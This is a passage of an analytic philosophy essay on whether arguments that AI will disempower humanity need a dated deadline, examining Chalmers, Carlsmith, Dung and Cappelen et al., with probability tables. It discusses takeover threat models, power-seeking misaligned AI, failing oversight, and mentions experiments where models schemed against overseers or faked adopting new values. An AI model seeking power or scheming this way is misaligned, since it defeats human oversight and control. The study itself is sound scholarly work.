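# Do arguments that AI will disempower humanity need a near-term date?

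## What are the arguments, and where does a date appear in them?

Several philosophers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) may permanently disempower humanity, meaning that humanity would lose the ability to determine its own future and never regain it. Extinction is one form of disempowerment. In another, people would survive but live roughly as chimpanzees do today, in conditions that others decide and that they have little or no influence over. These philosophers usually also give a time by which disempowerment will or may happen. Some name a year, such as 2070 or 2100, and others give a looser span, such as "within centuries". The words that set this limit, in a premise or in the conclusion, are the argument's timing clause.

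A related term is existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Because disempowerment concerns who controls the future rather than how good the future can still be, inferring one from the other requires a further premise.

### Early dates

People put dates on the idea long before anyone set it out in premises. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 talk on BBC radio, the mathematician Alan Turing raised the possibility that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. He compared it with the possibility that pigs or rats might do so, which troubles nobody because it would take several million years if it happened at all. He said the danger from machines was much closer: "If it comes at all it will almost certainly be within the next ..." Turing left open whether machines would ever overtake people, and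 said only by when it would happen if it did. He gave a nearer date for a smaller achievement, thinking it probable that at the end of the twentieth century people would be able to program a machine whose typewritten answers a questioner could hardly tell from a man's.

Fourteen years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) considered it "more probable than not" that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which had thirty-five years left. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early,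 so he did not present the near date as bad news.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's forecast and added his own, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge named specific years because the deadline in a forecast for "the next thirty years" moves later each time someone repeats it.

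### The arguments in premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. ("Singularity" is his word for the intelligence explosion.) He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The shortest version of the argument contains no time words. AI+ will exist; if AI+ exists, then AI++ will exist too; so AI++ will exist. Chalmers then splits the opening premise in two and adds timing clauses, here in italics:

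1. AI will exist *before long*.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist *soon after*.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist *soon after*.

Chalmers concludes that AI++ will exist *before too long*. Every line of his argument also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. His examples include a lack of inclination, active prevention, and disasters such as nuclear war.

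This is an argument only for superintelligence. Chalmers lists an end to the human race among the possible dangers of an intelligence explosion and a cure for all known diseases among its possible benefits, but neither appears in the premises.

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, does go on to disempowerment. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, AI systems with three properties:

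- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world, and carry them out.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the physical world.

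A system can have one of these properties and lack another. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves in the required sense, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the game. Writing a business plan on request makes a language model a planner only if it writes the plan to advance its own objectives. APS systems need not be superintelligent, and Carlsmith deliberately defined them broadly enough to include some that might not be very threatening by themselves.

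In plain words, the argument has this form. *By 2070*:

1. Building APS systems will become possible and financially feasible.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Developers will find it much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will run into situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, and with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
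5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The year appears only once, in the words above the list, and applies to all six premises. Each premise after the first also assumes that the earlier ones are true. For the whole argument to be true, people must be able to build APS systems by 2070 and must have deployed some by then, and those systems must already have caused great damage and gone on to disempower humanity.

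Premise 6 links the two terms defined at the start, disempowerment and existential catastrophe. Carlsmith takes theLatter term from the philosopher Toby Ord and loosely defines it as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to human civilization. Someone who expected AI systems to do something valuable with the world could accept premise 5 and reject premise 6. Carlsmith adds that he is concerned about disempowerment that people did not choose. He thinks sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, but that humanity should do so deliberately.

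In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung published a related argument with five premises. It turns on misaligned AI, which is AI that does not try to do what its designers want it to do. Dung writes the deadline into every line, and it is again in italics here:

1. *By 2100*, humanity will be capable of building AI that could permanently disempower it.
2. If humanity has that capability *by 2100*, someone will build such AI *by 2100*.
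3. If someone builds such AI *by 2100*, someone will build a misaligned version of it *by 2100*.
4. If someone builds a misaligned version *by 2100*, then someone will, *by 2100*, build one that also tries to disempower humanity permanently.
5. If someone builds AI *by 2100* that is misaligned, capable of disempowering humanity and trying to do so, it will succeed *by 2100*.

The argument concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity *by 2100*. The date appears ten times: once in the first premise, twice in each of the others, and once in the conclusion.

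Two of Dung's definitions affect what the dates mean. Saying that humanity is "capable" of building a certain AI by 2100 means that such AI will exist by then if companies, states and other key actors put enough effort into building it and little enough into stopping it. The first premise therefore leaves open whether they will make that effort. The second premise is that they will, and Dung supports it by pointing to commercial and military incentives and to the number of actors who could join in. An AI is "capable" of disempowering humanity if it would succeed whenever it tried, which is a stronger condition than having some chance of success.

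The deadline also appears in the reasons Dung gives for the premises. To show that people can build such AI by 2100, and not just eventually, Dung uses a projection by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which the computing power available for training the largest AI models grows by roughly ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100. The length of the period also matters for the later premises. Because computing power gets cheaper and new algorithms leak out, Dung thinks it likely that by 2100 many companies and states, and perhaps even small groups of citizens, will be able to build powerful AI. Each of them would then have to get its system's goals right at the first attempt.

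### Why these dates?

None of the three authors derives the date from the argument. Chalmers is the least concerned with it, writing that precise values are not too important. He stipulates that "before long" means within centuries, though many advocates of the singularity had spoken of decades. Besides Good and Vinge, he cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1996 predicted a singularity by 2021 and later gave up the estimate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 predicted human-level AI by 2030. Some of these forecasts rested on trends in computer hardware, which Chalmers thought a poor guide. In 2010 he saw software as the main obstacle, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He says that allowing centuries rather than decades makes the prediction conservative but keeps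 the period close enough to the present for the conclusion to be interesting.

Carlsmith picked a year within the lifetimes of many of his readers because he wanted to keep vividly in mind that he and they, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. He says that the main arguments do not require the relevant systems to be developed within any particular period, though timing can matter in other ways, such as how much people can learn about future risks from present systems and conditions. He also tells readers with other forecasts to use their own figures, or another milestone of AI progress if they prefer. The year does limit the period that one of his conclusions covers. He writes that if he learned that one or more of his premises were false, he would feel much less worried, "at least for the next half-century".

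Dung, too, says that the chosen year, 2100, is not obligatory. A later year makes the argument more plausible, but an earlier one makes the conclusion more radical and more important in practice. Dung calls 2100 a pragmatic balance because it is late enough that humanity could plausibly have the necessary technology and early enough that children born today are likely to witness the disempowerment.

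A later deadline makes the conclusion more likely to be true, since anything that has happened by 2070 has also happened by 2100, and more could happen in between. But a later deadline may also matter less to readers. Carlsmith and Dung both want a conclusion about people who are already alive, while Chalmers, who allows centuries, wants only a period near enough to hold someone's interest.

### Dated, undated and conditional versions

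Since the authors treat their years as replaceable, we can distinguish three versions of an argument. In the dated version, the premises and conclusion include a deadline, "by year T". The undated version replaces "by year T" with "at some time". The conditional version covers only what follows if someone builds dangerous AI, and leaves open whether or when anyone will.

Applied to Dung's argument, the three conclusions look like this:

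| Version | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Dated | AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. |
| Undated | AI will permanently disempower humanity at some time. |
| Conditional | If someone builds AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity, AI will permanently disempower humanity. |

The dated conclusion entails the undated one, but not the other way round. The conditional conclusion is compatible with the belief that nobody will ever build such AI. It follows from premises 3, 4 and 5 of Dung's argument together, once the year is removed from them. Carlsmith's premises 3 to 5 likewise describe what happens once people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, but the probabilities he attaches to his premises are specific to 2070.

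Chalmers gives both an undated and a dated version of his argument, though for a different conclusion. Carlsmith and Dung give dated arguments, while the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne give an undated argument for catastrophe from AI.

Any version can also include another kind of condition, such as Chalmers's "absent defeaters". Similarly, Dung invites readers who cannot judge how likely a collapse of technological progress is to read the whole argument assuming that none occurs. Such conditions do not make a version conditional in the sense used here, because "There will be superintelligence within centuries unless something interrupts the work" is still a claim about when superintelligence will arrive.

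### Two clocks

A deadline for disempowerment runs two quantities together. One is the date at which dangerous AI arrives, and the other is the delay between its arrival and the harm. These are the argument's arrival clock and its harm clock. If the AI arrives in year *a* and the harm follows *d* years later, the harm meets a deadline *T* only if

*a* + *d* ≤ *T*.

If AI arrived in 2065 and took ten years to disempower humanity, it would do so after a 2070 deadline but before a 2100 one. If it arrived in 2095 and took just as long, it would do so after both.

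Chalmers uses "before long" for the arrival of AI and defines it as within centuries. He uses "soon after" for each of the two steps that follow, from AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++, and defines it as within decades. He thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for these steps, but again prefers the more conservative figure. "Before too long", in his conclusion, is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon after"s. That is also within centuries, if we allow an extra century or so. His estimates stop when superintelligence (AI++) exists, so they cover only part of the time between the arrival of AI and any harm.

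The same separation appears in the older texts. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and then asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that", a question he could answer only with analogies. In another talk, from about 1951, Turing gave no year for the start of machine thinking, but said that once it had started it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

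It is even possible to fix the later steps exactly and leave the arrival date entirely open. Chalmers reports such an argument from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and, in a shorter form, from Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that machines as able as human designers take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

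2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

On these assumptions, speed would grow without limit within four years of the machines' arrival, whether they arrived in 2030 or 2300. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would prevent unlimited growth, but he thinks speed and intelligence might still go far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time.

Carlsmith gives no figure for the harm clock. He discusses it under "take-off", the transition from a lower level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. A take-off could be very fast, or faster than past trends would suggest. It could leave one actor far ahead of all others, or it could accelerate as AI systems speed up AI research. Carlsmith thinks these possibilities make an important difference, partly because a short interval between the first warning signs and highly capable systems gives people less time to respond. But he assumes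 none of them, and holds that serious risks can arise without them. His 2070 deadline applies to the disempowerment as well as to the arrival of the AI systems, so any delay between the two has to end before then.

In Dung's argument, the deadline for harm appears only in the fifth premise, that AI which is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to do so will succeed by 2100. Dung notes that, given the strong sense of "capable", only the date keeps this premise from being a tautology, because AI built before 2100 might succeed only after 2100. Dung finds this implausible and expects such AI to arrive early enough, and act quickly enough, to meet the deadline. Dung concedes that if it succeeded shortly after 2100 instead, the argument would be wrong as stated, though its broader significance would remain.

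## Does the argument still work without the date?

Dung's argument remains valid if we take the year out. With "at some time" in place of "by 2100", it reads:

1. *At some time*, humanity will be capable of building AI that could permanently disempower it.
2. If humanity *at some time* has that capability, someone will *at some time* build such AI.
3. If someone *at some time* builds such AI, someone will *at some time* build a misaligned version of it.
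4. If someone *at some time* builds a misaligned version, someone will *at some time* build one that also tries to disempower humanity permanently.
5. If someone *at some time* builds AI that is misaligned, capable of disempowering humanity and trying to do so, it will *at some time* succeed.

The conclusion is that AI will at some time permanently disempower humanity. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Every premise after the first has the form "if P, then Q", where P follows from the earlier premises. The argument is therefore valid with any time phrase, provided we use the same one throughout. Mixing phrases can make it invalid. If humanity will have the capability "at some time", but premise 2 covers only a capability that exists by 2100, we can't conclude anything about a capability that arrives in 2150.

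### What removing the date changes

Removing the date weakens both the conclusion and premise 1, since each dated claim entails its undated version. This makes the premise easier to accept. Dung defends the dated premise with a projection of computing power and the hypothesis that larger versions of today's models will be enough, but one can defend the undated premise without either. Someone who thinks that language models lack an essential ingredient of intelligence can doubt the 2100 date and still expect researchers to find the ingredient by 2300. They could reject the undated premise only if they believed that nobody will ever find it, or that civilization will end or permanently collapse first.

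Removing the date has a less simple effect on premises 2 to 5, because each has a date in both halves. A later date in the "then" half makes the premise easier to satisfy, but a later date in the "if" half makes it cover more cases. So for each of premises 2 to 4, neither the dated nor the undated version entails the other. Suppose humanity becomes capable of building the AI in 2095 and someone builds it in 2105. Then the dated premise 2 is false and the undated one is true. Now suppose humanity first becomes capable in 2150 but never builds the AI. Then the undated premise is false, but the dated one has no counterexample, since nobody had the capability by 2100.

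A later deadline cannot lower the probability that all five premises are true together. They are all true only if the capability, the building, the misalignment, the attempt and the success all happen by the deadline, and anything that has happened by 2100 has also happened by 2500. If, for illustration, the capability has a 50% chance of existing by 2100, and there is then a 90% chance that someone builds the AI by that date, the chance of both is 45%. For 2500, the figures might be 90% and 60%, perhaps because a lasting ban is more likely by then. Premise 2 has become less likely, but the chance of both has risen to 54%.

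### How a deadline can make a premise false

Dung points out that a deadline can make premise 5 false through timing alone, because AI might try to disempower humanity in 2099 but not succeed until 2101. The deadline can make premises 2, 3 and 4 false in the same way.

Premise 2 is that someone will build the AI if humanity can. Dung's definition of the capability allows for the time construction takes at full effort, but not for slower work. If a crash programme could finish in 2099 but an ordinary commercial one finishes in 2103, premise 2 is false, even though nobody decided against building it.

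Premise 3 is that someone will build a misaligned version. Dung defends it partly by the number of actors who will be able to build such AI, which takes time to grow. If the first system appears in 2098 and its developers align it successfully, others have two years to build a misaligned one before the premise's 2100 deadline. A misaligned system built in 2106 would not satisfy the premise.

Similarly, premise 4 would be false if the first misaligned system had goals that disempowering humanity would not serve and a more dangerous system followed in 2104. Dung expects misaligned AI to behave well until it is confident of success. A long wait can make premise 5 false if waiting already counts as trying to disempower humanity, or premise 4 false if it does not.

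Small delays can also add up. Suppose humanity becomes capable of building the AI in 2085, someone builds it in 2088, a misaligned version follows in 2093, one that tries to disempower humanity exists in 2097, and it succeeds in 2101. No gap is longer than five years, but the conclusion is false by one year. If the sequence had started five years earlier, every premise would be true. A person who expects the AI to arrive late in the century can therefore reject one of the later premises for that reason alone, without any doubts about how AI would behave.

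The undated version has none of these cases. Its premise 5 is true by definition, which leaves four premises to defend. But defending premises 2 to 4 now means arguing that humanity will not hold off the danger permanently, while the dated version only required arguing that humanity would not hold it off until 2100.

### Surviving for thousands of years

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2025) gives the fullest argument of this kind. Its two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise contains a date, but the paper says they are meant to cover a period of a few thousand years. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025), a commentary on the paper, points out that we should read both premises with that limit. Strictly speaking, then, the argument has a deadline, but it is so distant that a delay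 of ten or fifty years makes almost no difference.

Cappelen and colleagues use "the destruction of humanity" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their destiny. They do not include a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people much freedom in their personal lives. Dung might well count that world as disempowerment, so the two arguments are not about exactly the same outcome.

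The authors ask how humanity could survive, and describe four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI exists, but people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

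A technical plateau that lasted until 2100 would be enough to make Dung's first premise false. Without the date, the plateau would have to last for millennia. Cappelen and colleagues consider whether one might occur because larger language models will not learn to plan, or because developers will run out of human data to train them on. They reply that these points may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. The plateau would also have to come before AI became dangerous, and they argue that this could happen before superintelligence, because millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and its weapons might be enough. Their later *Responses to Critics* (2025) adds that fairly weak AI would also count as powerful enough if it brought about extinction over hundreds of years.

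A ban also has to last, so Cappelen and colleagues look for one that would be an equilibrium, meaning that no party would have sufficient reason to abandon it. One option is to keep present systems and forbid stronger ones, but the line between them would be fuzzy. Stricter options are to ban machine learning altogether, or even artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. Any country or company that left the ban could expect large rewards, while everyone would share the risk. They think a sufficiently frightening accident is one of the most plausible routes to a ban, citing the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the effect of the Three Mile Island accident on nuclear power in the United States. But none of their examples has influenced technology for close to a thousand years.

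Oversight suffers most from the long horizon. The authors argue that every safety method passes through something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and that small risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose oversight fails disastrously with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one such failure in *n* years is

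1 − 0.999ⁿ.

A constant 1 in 1,000 chance of disempowerment each year adds up to about 7% over 75 years and 95% over 3,000 years. To keep the total below 5%, the yearly risk would have to be under about 1 in 1,500 for the shorter period and 1 in 58,000 for the longer one. Oversight that keeps the risk tolerable until 2100 could therefore be far too weak to do so until the year 5000.

The yearly risk need not stay constant. It might shrink if people use AI to make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues reply that new capabilities will sometimes appear before anyone has learned to control them, and that over a long enough time these dangerous periods could be enough to destroy humanity. They also doubt that developers would stop at a safe level, because developers who have a safe system will be tempted to build a more powerful one.

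For alignment, removing the date has a mixed effect. This story can come true without AI loving humanity, as long as AI has no reason to destroy it. The paper describes AI systems that leave Earth without harming anyone. Developers would then go back to building systems they could use, and those might not be harmless, so more time gives AI more chances to do harm. But a few centuries might also allow people to escape to other planets, some of which might not interest AI.

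Svarc objects that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since nation-states have conflicting goals and have not destroyed humanity, and that wanting some power does not mean being willing to do anything to get it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because their powers are comparable, whereas humans may be unable to deter a far stronger AI. They add that over thousands of years there is a serious risk that nation-states will cause an extinction-level catastrophe too. This answers the analogy, but if the length of the period makes even nation-states a serious threat, part of the risk they attribute to AI comes from the length of the period and not from anything special about AI.

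### The probabilities

Cappelen and colleagues use the four stories to estimate the chance that humanity perishes, which happens only if all four fail. They multiply the chance that there is no technical plateau by the chance that there is no ban given no plateau, and continue in the same way through alignment and oversight. They work through several sets of figures. The first four columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

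| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each single story differ only by a factor of nine. The authors reject the strong optimist's figures because every story faces serious difficulties, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". In a shorter calculation, they assume at most an 80% chance of surviving through a plateau of either kind, which leaves at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI appears. To keep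 the total risk under 5%, the chance that alignment or oversight succeeds would then have to be at least 75%.

These figures are illustrations, and the paper does not calculate how they depend on the time horizon, though they would have to change with it. Someone who gives a technical plateau a 50% chance of lasting until 2100 should give it a lower chance, perhaps far lower, of lasting for the next 3,000 years. The 6.25% therefore reflects a quite hopeful view of the very long run, and we cannot read it as the risk by 2100.

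In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that the moderate optimist's 50% chance that oversight works is too high. Some methods of oversight rely on aligned AI, so they fail whenever alignment does. If half of the chance that oversight works comes from such methods, that chance falls to 25% once alignment has failed, and the risk rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. If oversight could also work through a ban, and the ban has failed too, the risk rises to about 10.4%. These calculations spread probability evenly over possibilities one knows nothing about, which Grossi admits is controversial.

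The four stories may also leave something out. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025), a commentary on the article, gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others might stop it. People would not be overseeing these systems in any ordinary sense, but humanity might survive. Overlooking ways to survive leads us to overestimate the risk, so Dung regards the result of the survival-story method as an upper bound. An argument like Dung's own underestimates the risk because it follows one route to disempowerment, through misaligned AI, and leaves out others, such as people who misuse AI on purpose. Its result is a lower bound, and Dung recommends using both methods together.

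Dung thinks adding a fifth category for "all other survival stories" would not help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of. Grossi shows that giving the unknown stories a 50% chance would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3.1%. If there were four unknown stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk would fall to 0.39%.

Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound, and they are willing to add the world of many AI systems as a fifth story. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on it. This comparison assumes that we know the ways of surviving powerful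 AI about as well as we know the reasons for missing parties, but nobody has that kind of experience with AI.

The two bounds also cover different periods. That does not prevent us from combining them, because the risk by 2100 cannot be greater than the risk over a few thousand years:

lower bound for 2100 ≤ risk by 2100 ≤ risk over millennia ≤ upper bound for millennia.

However, the resulting range may be too wide to be very useful for either period. It also holds only if both bounds are about the same outcome. Dung suggests that a lower bound above the upper bound would reveal a mistake in one of the estimates. But if one estimate includes political rule by AI and the other leaves it out, the lower bound could be above the upper bound even if both estimates are correct.

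### If anyone builds it

A conditional version of the argument avoids the question of whether or when AI will arrive. The best-known example is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which "it" is superhuman AI. Predictions of this form are common. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who sorted predictions about AI into types, cite the economist Robin Hanson's 1994 prediction that if we build human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run, it will cause mass unemployment.

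The title covers Dung's premises 3 to 5 in a single claim, with extinction in place of the broader notion of disempowerment. It leaves out premises 1 and 2, so to get a probability that anyone will die because of AI, we would also need the probability that someone builds superhuman AI. Even without that probability, if the claim is true, nobody who wants humanity to survive should build superhuman AI, whether in 2030 or in 2300.

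Even without a date, the sentence still depends on time in some respects. "If anyone builds it" could mean "if anyone builds it with anything like present knowledge" or "whenever anyone builds it". The second claim is broader and much harder to defend, since people may learn to build such AI more safely. "Everyone dies" also needs a time limit, because everyone dies eventually, with or without AI. The intended claim must be that the AI would kill everyone, and soon enough for the deaths to be its doing.

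### Can an undated prediction turn out false?

The prediction that AI will disempower humanity by 2100 can be checked in 2101. Without the date, the prediction could still be confirmed, but it seems impossible to refute, because a defender can answer "not yet" for as long as humanity survives and keeps its power. Confirmation would also be of little use, because few people might be left to learn from it and none would be in a position to act on it.

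Some events would refute the undated prediction, such as human extinction from another cause or a proof that the required kind of AI is impossible. More importantly, people can test the reasons for the prediction long before AI would disempower humanity. In their reply to Svarc, Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models schemed against their overseers or pretended to have accepted new values. They also suggest estimating how likely oversight is to succeed from the track record of "scalable oversight", in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Results like these can raise or lower the probability of the argument's premises.

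A conditional prediction can have a deadline without having a calendar date. "If anyone builds superhuman AI, it will disempower humanity within ten years" would be refuted if someone built the AI and humanity were still in control ten years later. The claim is testable because it limits the time between building the AI and disempowerment. It doesn't limit how long the AI takes to arrive, so years that pass before anyone builds it are no evidence either way. Suppose someone is 90% sure of the claim and gives the remaining 10% to a rival view, that the ten years will certainly pass safely. Their odds are 9 to 1. A safe decade after the AI is built would refute the claim outright, because the claim rules it out. If the claim were only that disempowerment within ten years has a 90% chance, a safe decade would be ten times as likely on the rival view, and the odds would fall from 9 to 1 to 0.9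 to 1.

Naming a year does not guarantee a serious test of the argument. Dung thinks the argument would still be significant if disempowerment came shortly after 2100. If 2100 passed without disempowerment, the dated conclusion would therefore be false, but people would have little reason for relief.

### Does almost anything happen eventually?

Another objection is that an undated prediction is too easy to make. An event with a fixed chance of happening each century, however small, becomes almost certain given enough centuries. We could therefore predict disempowerment by AI, nuclear war and many other disasters without learning anything about AI.

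But this reasoning works only if the risk continues and doesn't shrink too quickly. If the risk from AI is 1% in the first century and halves in each century after that, the total stays below 2% forever. Other dangers also lower the chance that AI ever disempowers humanity. Suppose that in every century AI has a 1% chance of disempowering humanity for good, and other causes have a 9% chance of wiping humanity out first. One of these will eventually happen, but the chance that it is disempowerment by AI is only 10%.

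An undated argument therefore has to show that the danger from AI will never become permanently low. The dispute over the four survival stories is mainly about this. Cappelen and colleagues argue that members of a ban would have reasons to leave it, that harmless AI would not stop developers from building other kinds, and that having safe systems would tempt developers to take new risks. If they are right, the claim that AI will disempower humanity "at some time" is substantial and has reasons behind it. If a ban or a method of oversight could sustain itself, a longer horizon would add little danger once it was in place. The arguments from Cappelen and colleagues are about incentives, though, and they have no record of any technology over thousands of years to check them against.

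### How soon is "soon"?

Hanson raised the same worry about Chalmers's argument for superintelligence, which set a loose limit of "within centuries". He argued in a commentary that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting because ordinary growth would bring it about anyway. In many mental tasks, he said, civilization is already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse. Growth has also sped up. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and every thousand years among farmers, and the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years. Another acceleration of that size could make the economy double every few months.

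In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers objected that Hanson "ignores the crucial temporal element". The Flynn effect has raised IQ scores by about three points a decade. Over 300 years that would add 90 points, enough at best for what Chalmers calls AI+, but not for superintelligence. Cultural and economic growth took 100,000 years to produce a change as great as the one from mouse to human, and Chalmers said that Hanson gave no argument that such a change would happen within centuries. Hanson had given one, by pointing to earlier accelerations in growth, though two accelerations are weak evidence for a third. Chalmers could make this reply only because his conclusion had a time limit. He conceded that the Flynn effect might lead to superintelligence "given enough time".

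The limit also helped Chalmers answer critics who thought he expected too much. The computer scientist Igor Aleksander considered human-level AI far off. Chalmers replied that this distance casts doubt on forecasts of years and perhaps decades, but hardly on forecasts of centuries. The literary theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for the rest of the brain's structure, and a third for its body and surroundings. He admitted these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Allowing centuries made his premises plausible, and the limit was still short enough that his conclusion did not follow from ordinary growth.

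The philosopher Jesse Prinz raised a different difficulty, that humanity might be destroyed before superintelligence arrives. According to Chalmers, Prinz argued that if superintelligence is likely, we are probably simulations created by superintelligent beings, who would probably destroy us before we became a threat to them. Chalmers replied that these beings might run millions of simulations without watching them, and have little to fear from any. Prinz also suggested that humanity might destroy itself first, through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers replied only that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters". That qualification protects his conclusion, but the longer "before long" lasts, the more time there is for a defeater to occur, and the weaker his conclusion is as a forecast.

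Hanson's blog post *When Is "Soon"?* quotes Chalmers's reply that humans could not rely on contracts and law to protect them from AI because AI would be enormously more powerful. Hanson thought this made sense if a single machine suddenly outgrew everyone else, but not if the next 300 years contained as much change as the last 100,000. In the second case, he argued, each generation would live alongside another of roughly comparable power, and the two could manage their conflicts as generations always have. He concluded that Chalmers should either admit that he had the sudden case in mind or explain why the same fears arise without it.

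Hanson advises replacing "soon" with a claim that one thing will happen in a short time relative to something else that matters. If a doctor tells you that you will die of cancer soon, what matters is whether you will die before someone finds a cure, or before your children have grown up. A cancer that progressed ten times faster than expected might not trouble you if the search for a cure went a hundred times faster. Similarly, an argument for disempowerment could drop the year and claim that AI will gain power faster than people learn to control it. That claim could be true whether the AI is built in 2040 or 2400.

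## How does the chance of early arrival multiply through the premises?

Someone who drops the year, as Hanson advises, no longer has to say how likely dangerous AI is to arrive by then. Carlsmith kept the year, and in 2021 he gave each of his six premises a probability and multiplied them:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 5.1%.

Carlsmith rounded this to a 5% chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He called the estimate subjective and highly unstable. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

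Each figure is conditional on the premises before it. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance that AI will disempower humanity if people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to, safe ones are much harder to build, and power-seeking systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith thinks things would look dire by then, but he goes no higher than 40% because $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the world might still get the problem under control after that much damage.

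The last column of this table gives the total we would get by treating one premise as certain and leaving Carlsmith's other figures alone.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
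| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith based the 65% on his own judgment, research at Open Philanthropy and the opinions of experts. In Cotra's model, the chance of "transformative" AI by 2070 was more than 65%. On the public forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2038. In 2017, experts estimated the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. Their median was more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the question. They gave only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labor by the same year, although that sounds like much the same outcome. Carlsmith put little weight on their exact numbers.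 He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thought anything under 10% was "weirdly confident".

### How far the first figure can move the total

We can call the first figure the arrival probability, meaning the chance that people can build dangerous AI by a given date. The product of the other five is the conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if they can. Then

risk by 2070 = arrival probability × conditional risk
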